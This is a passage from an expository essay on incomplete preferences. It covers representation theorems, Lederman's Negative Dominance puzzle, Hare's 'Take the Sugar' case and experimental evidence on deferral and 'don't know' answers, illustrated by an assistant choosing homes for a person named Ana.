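This is impossible with uncountably many pairs. For some whole number k, infinitely many pairs have gains of at most k, because otherwise we could list all the pairs in order of their gains. If we take n of these pairs, with n larger than k, their gains add up to at most nk, which is less than n².

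So every utility function that respects these preferences rates a at least as high as a′, and any family of these functions would make a at least as good as a′. But Leonetti proves that someone can satisfy all his axioms without regarding a as at least as good as a′, so no family represents that person's preferences.

This does not contradict the earlier theorem, because the two continuity conditions differ. As n grows, the first lottery approaches a for sure and the second approaches a′ for sure. Dubra and colleagues' condition then requires the person to regard a as at least as good as a′. Leonetti's condition does not, because it applies only when expected utility converges for every possible utility function, and some functions grow too fast for it to converge here. He proves that a much stronger condition restores the theorem for outcome sets of any size, and asks whether a more modest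 strengthening would be enough.

McCarthy and colleagues had found a similar boundary in a more general setting, using the stronger continuity condition that Aumann considered and set aside. Under this condition, a family of utility functions that reproduces the preference exists whenever the space of options has countable dimension, but every space of uncountable dimension has a counterexample. The space of all lotteries over infinitely many prizes has uncountable dimension, so this condition cannot replace the one that Dubra and colleagues use.

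They also found an assumption that rules out the counterexamples. It requires a countable list of improvements such that, for any improvement, some finite multiple of one on the list outweighs it. When the list needs only one improvement, this is equivalent to the extra assumption that Shapley and Baucells needed. Dubra and colleagues had complained that it was hard to see what that extra assumption meant for a person's preferences, and the equivalence addresses their complaint. Ana's preferences satisfy the new assumption with a single improvement, from A to A+, which adds one point to each score. Eleven times this improvement outweighs any other change among her five homes or lotteries over them.

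These failures matter little to an assistant choosing for someone like Ana. The outcomes it can describe in words form a countable set, and the original theorem applies to sums of money up to a limit.

### Doubt about facts as well as values

So far, the lotteries have come with known probabilities. Often a person has to judge the probabilities herself, and she may be as unsure about them as about what she wants. Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, distinguishes four ways to represent this:

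- a set of probability distributions with one utility function;
- one probability distribution with a set of utility functions, as in the theorem above;
- a set of each, combined in every possible way;
- a set of pairs, each consisting of one probability distribution and one utility function.

The third is convenient when someone assesses beliefs and values separately, but Nau finds no compelling axioms to support it. The fourth is the most general because it allows a person's beliefs and values to be linked.

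Suppose Ana is considering three homes near a planned railway line. The worst has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. She has two views about the chance that the line will open and the utility of the middle home. In the first, the chance is 10 per cent and the utility is 0.1. In the second, the chance is 30 per cent and the utility is 0.4. The numbers come from an example by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane that Nau discusses.

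With utilities alone, we could always include the average of two members. To do the same here, we average each option's expected utilities under the two views. An option that gives Ana the best home if the line opens, and the worst otherwise, is worth 0.1 on the first view and 0.3 on the second, so 0.2 on average. An option that gives her the middle home if the line opens, and the worst otherwise, is worth 0.01 and 0.12, so 0.065 on average. On the average, the middle home is therefore worth 0.065/0.2 = 0.325 if the line opens. The same calculation gives 0.185/0.8, or about 0.231, if the line does not open.

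The average gives the same home a different utility depending on the railway, so it does not correspond to any pair of one probability and one utility function. The same is true of every other mixture of the two views. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, so a set of probability and utility pairs need not be convex.

It might seem better to average the probabilities and the utilities separately. This gives a 20 per cent chance that the line opens and a utility of 0.25 for the middle home. But this third view can contradict something on which both of Ana's views agree. Take two options:

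| | If the line opens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| X | 30% best, 60% middle, 10% worst | 3% best, 97% worst |
| Y | worst for certain | 60% middle, 40% worst |

Under Ana's first view, X has an expected utility of 0.063 and Y has 0.054. Under her second, X has 0.183 and Y has 0.168. X is higher under both, but under her third view Y is higher, with 0.120 to X's 0.114.

This makes the proof of a representation theorem harder. A separating surface still gives a function that respects the preference, but it may make the utility of a home depend on whether the railway line opens. The usual way to prevent this is an axiom of state-independence, which requires that if Ana prefers one home to another assuming the line opens, she also prefers it assuming the line does not open. This axiom is enough to give a single pair when preferences are complete, but Nau shows that when they are incomplete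 it guarantees only that at least one of the functions is a genuine pair. The axiom extends existing preferences from one case to another, and someone with incomplete preferences may have few to extend.

He gives an example with three possible states of the world. An option yields the worst outcome in the first state, a middle one in the second and the best in the third. From a few judgements about probabilities and preferences, the usual axioms imply only that the option is worth at least 0.5. But every probability-utility pair that fits the judgements gives it a value of at least 0.564, so the axioms fail to imply some preferences that all the pairs share.

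Nau therefore proposes a stronger axiom, which also applies when the comparison within one state is only part of a larger gamble. In the example, applying it once raises the lower limit from 0.5 to 0.54, and applying it repeatedly brings the limit towards 0.564. With the stronger axiom, some set of probability and utility pairs always reproduces a person's preference exactly.

Seidenfeld has suggested reaching the same result indirectly, using the rule that a person must have a preference if its opposite would violate the axioms. In the example, she cannot consistently regard a sure 0.55 as at least as good as the option, so she must prefer the option. But someone with incomplete preferences might have neither preference, so the rule needs separate justification.

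Evidence can settle only some of the disagreement within a set of pairs. If the railway line opens, its probability will be 1 in both of Ana's views, but the value of the middle home will still be 0.1 in one and 0.4 in the other.

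## Lotteries between options that cannot be compared

Ana prefers neither the city flat A nor the village house B to the suburban flat C, but she prefers some lotteries between A and B to C. The simplest is a fair coin toss, which scores 5 in each column against C's 4. If she chooses the toss over C, she is certain to get a home that she does not prefer to C.

### Negative Dominance

Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, raises the problem with a character called Mira, who cannot always rank a gain in marbles against a loss in matchsticks. He proposes a principle that would rule out Ana's preference for the coin toss:

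*Negative Dominance.* If a person prefers lottery L to lottery M, then she prefers at least one outcome of L to at least one outcome of M.

Every plausible theory of complete preferences implies that a lottery L is not better than a lottery M if no outcome of L is better than any outcome of M. This is because completeness makes every outcome of M at least as good as every outcome of L. With incomplete preferences, the outcomes may instead be incomparable, so the principle needs a separate argument.

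Lederman restricts it to people who do not care about gambling as such. Some people could prefer a coin toss to C because it spares them a decision. If Ana does not care about gambling as such, her preference for the coin toss has to come from what she could win, but she prefers neither prize to C.

He also compares two choices. In the first, the assistant offers Ana A, B and C, and she has no preference between any two of them. In the second, it instead offers her either C or a coin toss between A and B. The model makes the second choice easy, although it involves only the options she was stuck between in the first.

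He thinks the problem is that an average leaves out how the scores are spread over the outcomes. A coin toss between homes scoring (10, 10) and (0, 0) also averages (5, 5). Unlike the toss between A and B, this toss could give Ana a home that beats C in both columns.

One of his examples, with the numbers changed to fit Ana, looks even worse for the model. A lottery gives her the worse suburban flat D, at (3, 3), with a probability of 52 per cent, and homes scoring (12, 0) and (0, 12) with a probability of 24 per cent each. The average is (4.44, 4.44), so she prefers the lottery to C. Yet it never gives her a home that she prefers to C, and it usually gives her a worse one. *Parity, prospects, and predominance* (Doody 2019) objects to any theory that can require a choice that is no better than the alternatives and may well be worse.

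### The conflict with independence

One natural repair is to average the scores only when a lottery puts a single column at stake. Lederman shows that this is not enough, because independence brings the preference for the coin toss back. His argument uses these premises:

- If the outcomes of a lottery differ in only one column, Ana is indifferent between the lottery and a sure home with the average score.
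- A home that scores higher in one column and no lower in the other is better.
- Ana's preferences satisfy transitivity and independence.

The steps below follow his proof, with probabilities chosen so that it ends at A and B. Some of the imagined homes are far worse than any on Ana's list.

1. Ana is indifferent between C and a lottery that gives (10, 4) with probability ⅔ and (−8, 4) with probability ⅓. Only the career score varies, and it averages 4.
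2. She is also indifferent between C and a lottery that gives (4, 10) with probability ⅔ and (4, −8) with probability ⅓.
3. By independence, she is indifferent between C and a coin toss between those two lotteries. The toss gives (10, 4) and (4, 10) with probability ⅓ each, and (−8, 4) and (4, −8) with probability ⅙ each.
4. Replace (−8, 4) with (−8, 10), and (4, −8) with (10, −8). Both changes are improvements, so by independence she prefers the new lottery to C.
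5. Half of the time, the new lottery gives a career score of 10, and the family score is then 4 twice as often as it is −8. Within this half only the family score varies, and it averages 0, so this half is exactly as good as A. By the same reasoning, the other half is exactly as good as B.
6. By independence, the new lottery is exactly as good as a coin toss between A and B. Ana therefore prefers the coin toss to C, which violates Negative Dominance.

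Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that much weaker premises lead to the same conflict. Ana may dislike risk within a column, value each extra point less than the one before, or accept some trade-offs. Suppose she prefers one home to another whenever its weighted average is higher for every w between ⅓ and ⅔. She will then give up one point in either column for three in the other. But A's weighted average is about 3.3 at one end of that range and 6.7 at the other, so she still does not rank A against C, and the proof still works.

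A person can keep both independence and Negative Dominance by dropping the first premise. Suppose her family contains every function that never falls when either score rises. One of these functions gives 1 to homes that score at least 4 in both columns and 0 to all others, so it puts C above the coin toss. Another gives 0 to homes that score at most 4 in both columns and 1 to all others, so it puts the coin toss above C. She therefore leaves C and the coin toss unranked. But the same two functions also leave C unranked against an even chance of (100, 4) and (3, 4), where only her career is at stake. Lederman accepts that a rational person could have such preferences. His puzzle is about people like Ana, who can also be rational but who average scores within a column.

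### Which principle to give up

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reject Negative Dominance. They imagine a job offer with a choice of two packages. The plain package pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation. The mystery package has an even chance of being $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, so it averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is less of both. Someone who values money and vacation linearly would presumably prefer the plain package, even if she could not rank it against either possible outcome of the mystery package.

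Her preference needs no special liking for certainty, because money and vacation explain it. The same goes for Ana. Compared with C, the coin toss gives her six more career points on heads and four fewer on tails, and the reverse for family, so on average she gains in both. In Francis and Gustafsson's view, Negative Dominance requires a person to care about how whole outcomes rank, in addition to her reasons for ranking them.

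Lederman has the opposite complaint. If Ana must prefer the toss, then rationality requires her to value something about the lottery as a whole that neither prize has, and he asks why. He finds an explanation for people who believe that, of any two homes, either one is better or they are equally good, but that it is sometimes indeterminate which. Whatever the right weight between Ana's two columns, at least one of A and B beats C, and so does the coin toss. It is then determinate that the toss is better than C, but not that A is or that B is. The explanation does not help anyone who thinks there is no right weight.

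The philosopher Isaac Levi's theory offers a different explanation. On his rule, Ana may choose an option only if some utility function in the family ranks it first. No weight puts C first among A, B and C, so she may not choose C from the three, and her preference for the toss is no longer strange. But the rule allows her to choose C when the only other option is A, and also when it is B. Lederman finds it implausible that she could choose C in both cases but not when all three options are available.

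Independence is also open to question. Chambers, Melkonyan and Quiggin (2017), in *Incomplete Variational Preferences*, point out that its standard defences require people to rank every possible lottery, including elaborate compound ones, not just the options they face. A person with incomplete preferences may be unable to do that. Few models, however, drop both completeness and independence.

Lederman builds a theory that does so. Apart from transitivity, it has three main principles:

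- If Ana can rank all the outcomes of a lottery against one another, she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure home with the average scores.
- She prefers L to M if L stochastically dominates M. This means that the outcomes of L and M can be paired, chance for chance, so that L's outcome is never worse and is sometimes better.
- Her preferences satisfy Negative Dominance.

He proves that these are consistent. Under this theory, Ana prefers a coin toss between (10, 10) and (0, 0) to C, but she has no preference between C and a coin toss between A and B.

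A drawback of Lederman's theory is that independence fails in odd places. Step 3 or step 6 of the proof above must fail for Ana's preferences, and under his theory both do. At step 3, for example, she is indifferent between C and each of two lotteries, but not between C and a coin toss between those lotteries. Economists have long known that risk-averse people may violate independence, but their theories permit risk aversion without requiring it, and Ana is not risk-averse, so this does not explain her violation. Lederman has also not found a formula that does what expected utility does in the standard theory, and he remains undecided between the two principles.

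### Take the Sugar

"Take the Sugar" (Caspar Hare, 2010) presents an older puzzle that tests a different principle. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the lease for the city flat and which holds the lease for the village house. Someone then adds a discount to box 1, worth one point in each column.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | A+ (11, 1) | B+ (1, 11) |
| Box 2 | B (0, 10) | A (10, 0) |

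B+ is the village house with the discount. Box 1 scores 6 on both utility functions in the family and box 2 scores 5 on both, so Ana prefers box 1.

Hare argues for this without using averages. If box 2 instead held A on heads and B on tails, Ana's chances of getting each would be the same, so she should be indifferent to the swap. After the swap, box 1 would be better than box 2 however the coin landed, so she should prefer box 1. Lederman's theory gives the same result, since box 1 stochastically dominates box 2. This preference is also consistent with Negative Dominance, because Ana prefers A+ to A, even though they turn up on different sides of the coin.

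The opposing argument is that Ana may take either box. On heads the choice is between A+ and B, and on tails it is between B+ and A. She ranks neither pair, so she already knows that she would not prefer box 1 if she could look inside, and it seems that she may defer to her better-informed self. Francis and Gustafsson report that Miriam Schoenfield, and Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield jointly, have defended principles that allow this. Schoenfield, whom Lederman quotes, objects that a rule requiring box 1 imposes "requirements that transcend what we actually care about", because Ana can be certain that box 1 will bring her nothing better.

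Francis and Gustafsson reply that deferring to a better-informed self is not always right. Suppose one box holds A+ on heads and A on tails, and the other holds A on heads and A+ on tails. Ana knows she will not be indifferent between them once she sees inside, but she should be indifferent now. Defenders of the principle need to explain why she may copy a future lack of preference but not a future lack of indifference.

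They also reject the idea that a result which leaves the options unranked should simply count for neither. Suppose that Ana rolls a die, and three lotteries X, Y and Z pay out as follows:

| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A+ | B | A |
| Y | A | A+ | B |
| Z | B | A | A+ |

X is better than Y on a roll of 1 or 2, and on the other rolls the two are unranked, so Ana would prefer X to Y. For the same reason, she would prefer Y to Z and Z to X, so her preferences would form a cycle.

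Their own argument for the bonus supports Hare's swap. Let Z now be a damp basement that scores (0, 0). It is no better than A or B in either column, so the dispute about unranked options does not arise. Ana should not care which side of a coin gives her A and which gives her Z, and the same holds for B and Z. Now consider four lotteries on a die:

| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
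| L₁ | A | B | Z |
| L₂ | Z | B | A |
| L₃ | B | Z | A |
| L₄ | B | A | Z |

Each row after L₁ swaps Z with one of the homes in the row above and leaves the remaining result unchanged. By the sure-thing principle, Ana can ignore results that two lotteries share, so she is indifferent between each row and the next. By transitivity, she is indifferent between L₁ and L₄. These differ only in which rolls give A and which give B, so she should not care about that difference. The sure-thing principle is closely related to independence, and someone who rejects independence can also reject this proof.

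Lederman adds an objection that involves no bonus. Suppose that a first lottery gives (0, 4) on heads and (8, 4) on tails, and a second gives (4, 2) on heads and (4, 8) on tails. Only one column varies in each lottery, and the first averages (4, 4) while the second averages (4, 5), so Ana should prefer the second. But she does not prefer its result to the first lottery's on either heads or tails. The principle that lets her refuse the bonus therefore also lets her choose the first lottery.

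Hare set out and rejected the most developed theory that allows her to refuse the bonus. It lets her weigh family and career differently on heads than on tails. She could turn down a toss that adds 100 points to her family score on heads, takes away one point on tails, and leaves her career unaffected, because she could give family almost no weight on heads and almost all the weight on tails. This seems much harder to accept than having to take the bonus.

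### Two people and one coin

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, turn Negative Dominance into an argument that no two lives are incomparable. They ask which outcomes are better, not what one person prefers. Suppose that an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, and that this remains true if the artist is slightly better off. A coin toss will affect two people:

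| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | the first is an artist, the second a banker | the first is a banker, the second an artist |
| Lottery 2 | both are slightly better-off artists | both are bankers |

In both lotteries, each person has an equal chance of each career, but the artist's life is better in lottery 2. Lottery 2 is therefore better for each person, so by a principle called Personal Good it seems better overall. Yet every outcome of lottery 2 appears incomparable with every outcome of lottery 1, because at least one person's life in one outcome is incomparable with their life in the other. Negative Dominance then implies that lottery 2 is not better. If both principles are true, the two lives cannot be incomparable.

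Like Personal Good, the family model ranks lottery 2 above lottery 1. If we give these lives the scores of A, A+ and B and add the scores across the two people, lottery 2 averages (11, 11) and lottery 1 averages (10, 10).

Tarsney and colleagues consider several replies. Egalitarians already reject Personal Good, because it can favour a lottery that is sure to leave one person better off than the other. The two principles also conflict without incomparability when there is no limit to how many people might exist. In their example, each possible person has a two-thirds chance of a good life if they exist, but bad lives are certain to outnumber good ones by one. Neither principle can therefore be true without exception, which weakens the case for applying both to the case of two people and a coin flip.

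They think that defenders of incomparability would do best to give up Negative Dominance. Anyone who thinks Ana may refuse the bonus cannot give it up, because that view implies it. Lederman notes that giving up Negative Dominance in the two-person case does not settle Ana's case. Lottery 2 is better overall because it is better for each of two people, but Ana's career and family are not people with interests of their own.

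He also doubts that puzzles about lotteries can reveal much about the outcomes themselves. It is hard to say which of two casino bets is worth more, but that casts no doubt on the value of dollar bills, which are easy to compare. He concludes that his puzzle is some evidence for completeness, but not strong evidence.

### Tossing a coin for Ana

Suppose Ana lives in C and her assistant could arrange a toss between A and B. An assistant that follows her family of utilities will count the toss as an improvement, so it will never leave her in C when a toss is available, and it will accept any loss below one point in each column to arrange it. An assistant that follows Lederman's theory has no reason to move her, because she does not rank the toss against C.

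Ana's later ratings cannot show which assistant was right, because both theories predict that once she has A or B, she will say she does not prefer it to C. An assistant would have to ask her about the toss before the coin lands. If she says she prefers the toss, the assistant should also ask whether she would simply be glad not to have to decide, since she would then be valuing the toss itself.

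The bonus is an easier case. Her family of utilities and Lederman's theory both favour box 1, and the principles that let her refuse box 1 also let her take it. So all of these views permit an assistant to always take the bonus.

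## What the set stands for, and the evidence that people have such preferences

So far, Ana's two utility functions have stood for two ways of weighing her career against her family. She can defend both, and no further fact about her decides between them. That was an assumption about her case, and other people may be unable to rank their options for other reasons. Philosophers disagree about the reasons, and each explanation gives the set of utility functions a different meaning. Economists have run experiments to test whether people have incomplete preferences.

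### Four readings of the family

Career and family may be separate values with no exact exchange rate. Some rates would be unreasonable, such as one that accepts a miserable family life for a slightly shorter commute. But a range of rates would be acceptable, and each utility function in the set uses one of them. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz set out a model of this kind in 2022. On their account, one option is better than another if every permissible preference ordering ranks it higher, and neither is better if the permissible orderings disagree. On this reading, Ana makes no mistake if she comes to prefer A to B, or B to A, but she would be wrong to prefer D to C.

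Hájek and Rabinowicz also use the model to define degrees, so that one option can be almost better than another if nearly all permissible orderings rank it higher. But Ana's preferences do not determine what share of her family of utility functions rank A higher, because we can add redundant functions without changing what she prefers. Defining degrees therefore requires treating the set of permissible weightings, and some way of measuring it, as facts beyond her preferences.

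The philosopher John Broome thinks instead that "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, and we could draw the line in many acceptable places. Similarly, each member of the family is one acceptable way to make "better for Ana" precise. If some members rank A above B and others don't, it is indeterminate whether A is better. But every member ranks every pair, so it is still true that one of the two homes is better or they are equally good, though it is indeterminate which.

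Broome's argument concerns the edges of the gap. At a high enough price for the city flat, the village house is better, and at a low enough price the flat is. In the gap between, neither seems better. Ana's gap ends abruptly at the tenth price cut, but real people's gaps seem to have blurred edges. Suppose that at some price it is false that the house is better, but indeterminate whether the flat is. Broome holds that this imbalance would be enough to make the flat better, so no such price can exist. A gap in which it is plainly false that either home is better would therefore need sharp edges. He finds sharp edges implausible and concludes that the comparison is vague throughout the gap. Critics deny that the imbalance would make the flat better.

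Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Her best-known argument compares Mozart with Michelangelo. She starts with an artist so bad that he is clearly worse than Mozart, then improves him in small steps, each in a single respect, until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang thinks that no such step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Since neither is better and they are not equally good, she concludes that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. The argument's weak point is its use of small steps, because many arguments of this kind fail. For example, removing one hair never seems to make anyone bald, but removing all of them does.

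A set of utility functions represents options on a par and incomparable options in the same way, because in both cases some functions rank one option higher and others rank the other higher. Chang thinks the difference is that a person can give herself a reason for one of two options on a par by committing to it. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees that people can often form a preference they lacked by deliberating, without learning anything new. If that is right, the set describes a person's preferences at one time, and it may lose some of its functions when she makes up her mind.

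On the fourth reading, Ana has a single complete preference, but nobody, including her, knows exactly what it is. The family contains every utility function that might be hers. This reading is close to Regan's objection to the small-improvement test, and the case for it is better than one would expect from how few people support it.

Suppose you lift two suitcases and cannot tell which is heavier, and you still cannot tell after someone adds a pair of socks to one. This meets the small-improvement test for incomparability, but the weights are comparable and your arms are just not sensitive enough to tell them apart. Ana's sense of her own preferences may be equally coarse. People also often agonise over a decision for weeks and then feel that they have found out what they wanted all along.

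This reading also removes the puzzle about the coin toss. Whatever Ana's true weight is, she prefers the toss to the suburban flat C, and she also prefers at least one of A and B to C, even if she does not know which. Her preferences therefore satisfy Negative Dominance, completeness and independence.

The main difficulty is explaining what would make 0.53 Ana's true weight rather than 0.54. A scale can settle which of two suitcases is heavier, but the evidence for her preference is what she would choose and what she would say after reflection, and both may depend on the order in which she considers things. Wang adds an example from Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute and how his mother would fare, the choice would still seem hard. Wang reports that most philosophers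 who work on such choices think the difficulty lies in the values themselves. The example does not refute the fourth reading, though, because the student could know exactly what would happen and still not know which option he prefers.

### Sets and probabilities

If Ana's preference is complete but unknown, it is natural to assign a probability to each candidate utility function. Suppose the career-heavy function is hers with probability p and the family-heavy one with probability 1 − p. On average, A is then worth 10p and B is worth 10(1 − p), as if she had one utility function with w = p. The same is true of a probability distribution over all the weights between 0 and 1, because only the average weight matters. In both cases, averaging gives one utility function that ranks all ten pairs of homes.

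If p is 0.5, A and B tie at 5 but A+ is worth 6, so a person who averages in this way would choose A+ over B. Ana does not, and someone who believes that her preference is merely unknown has to explain why. One answer is that she has no single probability for each weighting, but then we need a set again, this time a set of probability distributions.

Averaging also requires a common scale for the utility functions, which Ana's preferences do not provide. At p = 0.2, B beats A by 8 to 2, but if we multiply the career-heavy column by ten, A beats B by 20 to 8.

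The two approaches also differ on the value of waiting. If p is 0.5 and Ana must choose between A and B now, she gets 5 on average. If she could first find out which function is hers, she would get 10 either way, so finding out is worth up to 5 points. If she has only the two weightings and no further fact decides between them, she has nothing to find out.

A distribution can also describe a person whose weighting fluctuates. She might give more weight to her career on 60 per cent of days and choose A on those days. She has a complete ranking each day, and only her choices over time look undecided. Economists call this stochastic choice, and it is one of the main rival explanations for the experimental results below.

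### Sets and lists of objectives

The utility functions in a family do not each represent one of a person's objectives, such as money or safety. Wang explains why a list of objectives is not enough. Software that pursues several objectives usually either adds them up with fixed weights, which ranks every option, or finds the Pareto-optimal options, meaning those that no available alternative improves on in one objective without doing worse on another. Neither method can identify which options a person finds incomparable.

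Wang's most extreme example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option is better on one objective, so both are Pareto optimal, but nobody finds the choice hard. Pareto optimality also cannot distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones. Wang compares a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges with one of 1 apple and 7 oranges. Both are Pareto optimal for anyone who likes both fruits, but people can differ in how they rank them. Switching from the second bundle to the first gains two apples and loses three oranges. The next table gives three people's exchange rates.

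| Person | Oranges that one apple is worth | How the bundles compare |
|---|---|---|
| Carla | exactly 1.5 | She is indifferent, because two apples are worth three oranges. |
| Daniel | any rate from 1 to 2 | He does not rank them, because two apples are worth between two and four oranges. |
| Eva | any rate from 2 to 3 | She prefers the apple-heavy bundle, because two apples are worth at least four oranges. |

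Carla, Daniel and Eva have the same two objectives but different families of utility functions. This is possible because each member of a family is a complete way of trading apples against oranges. Carla's family has one member, and Daniel's and Eva's each contain a range. We get each person's preference right if we compare the bundles by the members of that person's family rather than by the objectives.

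Wang's paper gives a medical example where the difference matters. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donor livers and recorded the deaths, transport distances and regional inequality under each. Policymakers can use the results to eliminate rules that do worse than another in every respect. Many rules remain, and the results don't show which of them the policymakers would find equally good, clearly worse or impossible to rank.

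Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let an expert label two options as incomparable. They attribute these labels to conflicts between objectives such as speed and safety, and say that a clear preference arises only when one option is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If the expert's utilities were speed and safety themselves, the expert could not prefer a one-second delay to a serious crash. The account fits real experts only if each utility already weighs speed against safety.

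### Paying to postpone a choice

Ordinary choices cannot show that a preference is missing. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, notes that if preferences are complete, a person's choices reveal them directly. If preferences may be incomplete, a person who chooses A over B may have no preference between them and may have picked A only because they had to choose one.

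Inconsistent answers are weak evidence that people have incomplete preferences. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) discusses a well-known finding from psychology that people's rankings change predictably with the method of asking. Some people choose between two options directly, while others state what value of one feature would make the options equally good. The changes suggest that many people have no clear preference. But a theorist can still assume that preferences are complete by studying them in only one setting, such as direct choice.

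Experimenters therefore offer people an alternative to choosing. In Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), *Are preferences complete?*, people compared a lottery with a sum of money. They could commit at once to a slightly improved version of either, or wait a week and choose from the original pair. Nobody with a complete and stable preference should wait, because if she likes the lottery at least as much as the money, the improved lottery is better than anything she could choose later, and the same holds the other way round. Waiting therefore rules out indifference, in the same way as the small-improvement test. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete".

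The design does not rule out that a person has a preference she doesn't yet know, because someone who expects to understand herself better in a week has a good reason to pay for the delay. She might also pay because she expects her tastes to change or likes to keep her options open.

Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, tested whether people choose more consistently when they are allowed not to choose. They showed people 26 menus of two to five headsets, drawn from the same five. One group had to pick a headset every time, and the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer selected one menu for each person, who then had to choose from it. One person in four received the chosen headset. Deferring cost these winners £1 in the first experiment and 50 pence in the second. Switching to a different headset cost them £4 in the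 first and £6 in the second.

The analysis covers 282 people. Of the 154 who were free to defer, 35 per cent did so at least once, and these people deferred on about 12 menus on average. In the first experiment, people could try out the headsets before their final choice, so some may have deferred to learn more about them. In the second they could not, and the deferral rate was not significantly different.

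People chose more consistently when they were free to defer. About 71 per cent of those who could defer never reversed a choice between two headsets, compared with 57 per cent of those who had to choose. But people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of randomly generated choices that would pass the same test. This shrank the gap from 14 percentage points to about 4, with scores of 0.61 for those who could defer and 0.57 for those who could not.

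Their strongest evidence comes from a questionnaire that measured how indecisive people were in general. Among the most indecisive third, only 47 per cent of those forced to choose were fully consistent, compared with 78 per cent of those free to defer. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70 and 72 per cent. We would expect this if forced choices make indecisive people choose between options that they do not rank.

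Two details weaken the result. In the first experiment, 58 people deferred on at least one menu that offered a single headset. They had nothing to compare, so some people defer for reasons other than incomparability. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these 58 but report that including them does not change the main results. In a third experiment, with lotteries instead of headsets, people who were free to defer were not significantly more consistent overall than those forced to choose.

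Costa-Gomes and colleagues also use the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between "tentative" incompleteness, which comes from limited information, and "assertive" incompleteness, which comes from an unresolved conflict of values. They accept that deferral alone cannot show which kind a person has.

### Letting people answer "I don't know"

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) gives the most detailed evidence, from asking people directly. Each of the 639 people in its main study made 50 comparisons between gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else. In each comparison, people could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say that they did not know how they ranked them.

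To reward careful answers, Nielsen and Rigotti used each person's rankings to predict which of two other gambles she would prefer, and then paid her the outcome of that gamble. The prediction left out any comparison she had marked "don't know", so people had a reason to answer "don't know" when a guess would distort the prediction.

About 39 per cent used it at least once, but only for about 3 per cent of all comparisons. Those who used it did so for about 7 per cent of their comparisons. So with simple gambles over small sums, many people find some options incomparable, but only in a small share of their choices.

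Nielsen and Rigotti have several reasons to think that "don't know" did not just mean indifference. When people compared a gamble with itself, 93 per cent ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 per cent said they did not know. People tended to report indifference when the gambles were similar and to answer "don't know" when they were very different. In comparisons with the gamble that paid $14 or $2, the average distance between the two gambles' payoffs was 6.0 when people reported indifference and 9.2 when they answered "don't know". This fits the family model, because utility functions with different attitudes to risk can disagree more about gambles that differ more in risk.

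The answers were also mostly consistent. If a person cannot rank a gamble against the reference gamble, she should not prefer the reference to something that pays more than the unranked gamble whatever happens. When people strictly ranked the reference against such a better gamble, they preferred the better gamble 87 per cent of the time, and the matching test for worse gambles gave 78 per cent. But the figures for indifference were almost identical, at 89 and 79 per cent, so this test cannot distinguish being unable to rank two gambles from being indifferent between them.

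Nielsen and Rigotti then tried to increase the number of "don't know" answers by hiding some payoffs or disguising them in complicated formulas. The share of people who gave the answer at least once rose to 76 per cent. Nielsen and Rigotti take this as a sign that people used the answer properly. It also shows that people say "don't know" when they lack information about the options, which is different from lacking a preference. The unknown-preference reading predicts the same answers.

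Missing information about the word of the day does not seem to be the main cause of the "don't know" answers in the original study. Of the people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43 per cent gave at least one such answer, compared with 36 per cent of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact probability, 37 per cent still gave such an answer. They conclude that most of the incompleteness comes from tastes, in this case attitudes to risk. A set of utility functions describes this kind of incompleteness.

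The same people also had to choose one gamble in each of the 50 comparisons, with the other two answers removed. In 14 per cent of the cases where they had ranked one gamble higher, they now chose the other one. If every such reversal reveals a missing preference, 98 per cent of the participants have incomplete preferences. In support of that reading, Nielsen and Rigotti found that people reversed their answers most often on the comparisons that other people had marked "don't know", with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80.

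Ordinary mistakes could produce the same pattern, because people make more of them on difficult comparisons. Even when one gamble paid more whatever the word was, people ranked it higher only 89 per cent of the time, and an error rate of that size could account for many of the reversals. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they cannot distinguish missing preferences from stochastic choice here, so the 39 per cent figure is much better supported than the 98 per cent figure.

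The share of people who report a missing preference depends heavily on the method. Nielsen and Rigotti cite a study from the 1980s in which about 10 per cent of people showed indecision. In a 2015 study, 87 per cent were unsure of at least one preference when they compared lotteries with a list of guaranteed sums.

### When people let chance decide

Some people who cannot rank two options would rather let a random device choose. Others randomise because they are indifferent, enjoy it, or want to hedge.

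In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl offered people a series of choices between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds on the same sums of money. The lottery's odds changed from one choice to the next, and people could take either option or let a random device pick. About half chose the random device more than once. Indifference cannot easily explain this, because someone who is indifferent at one set of odds should prefer the lottery when its odds improve.

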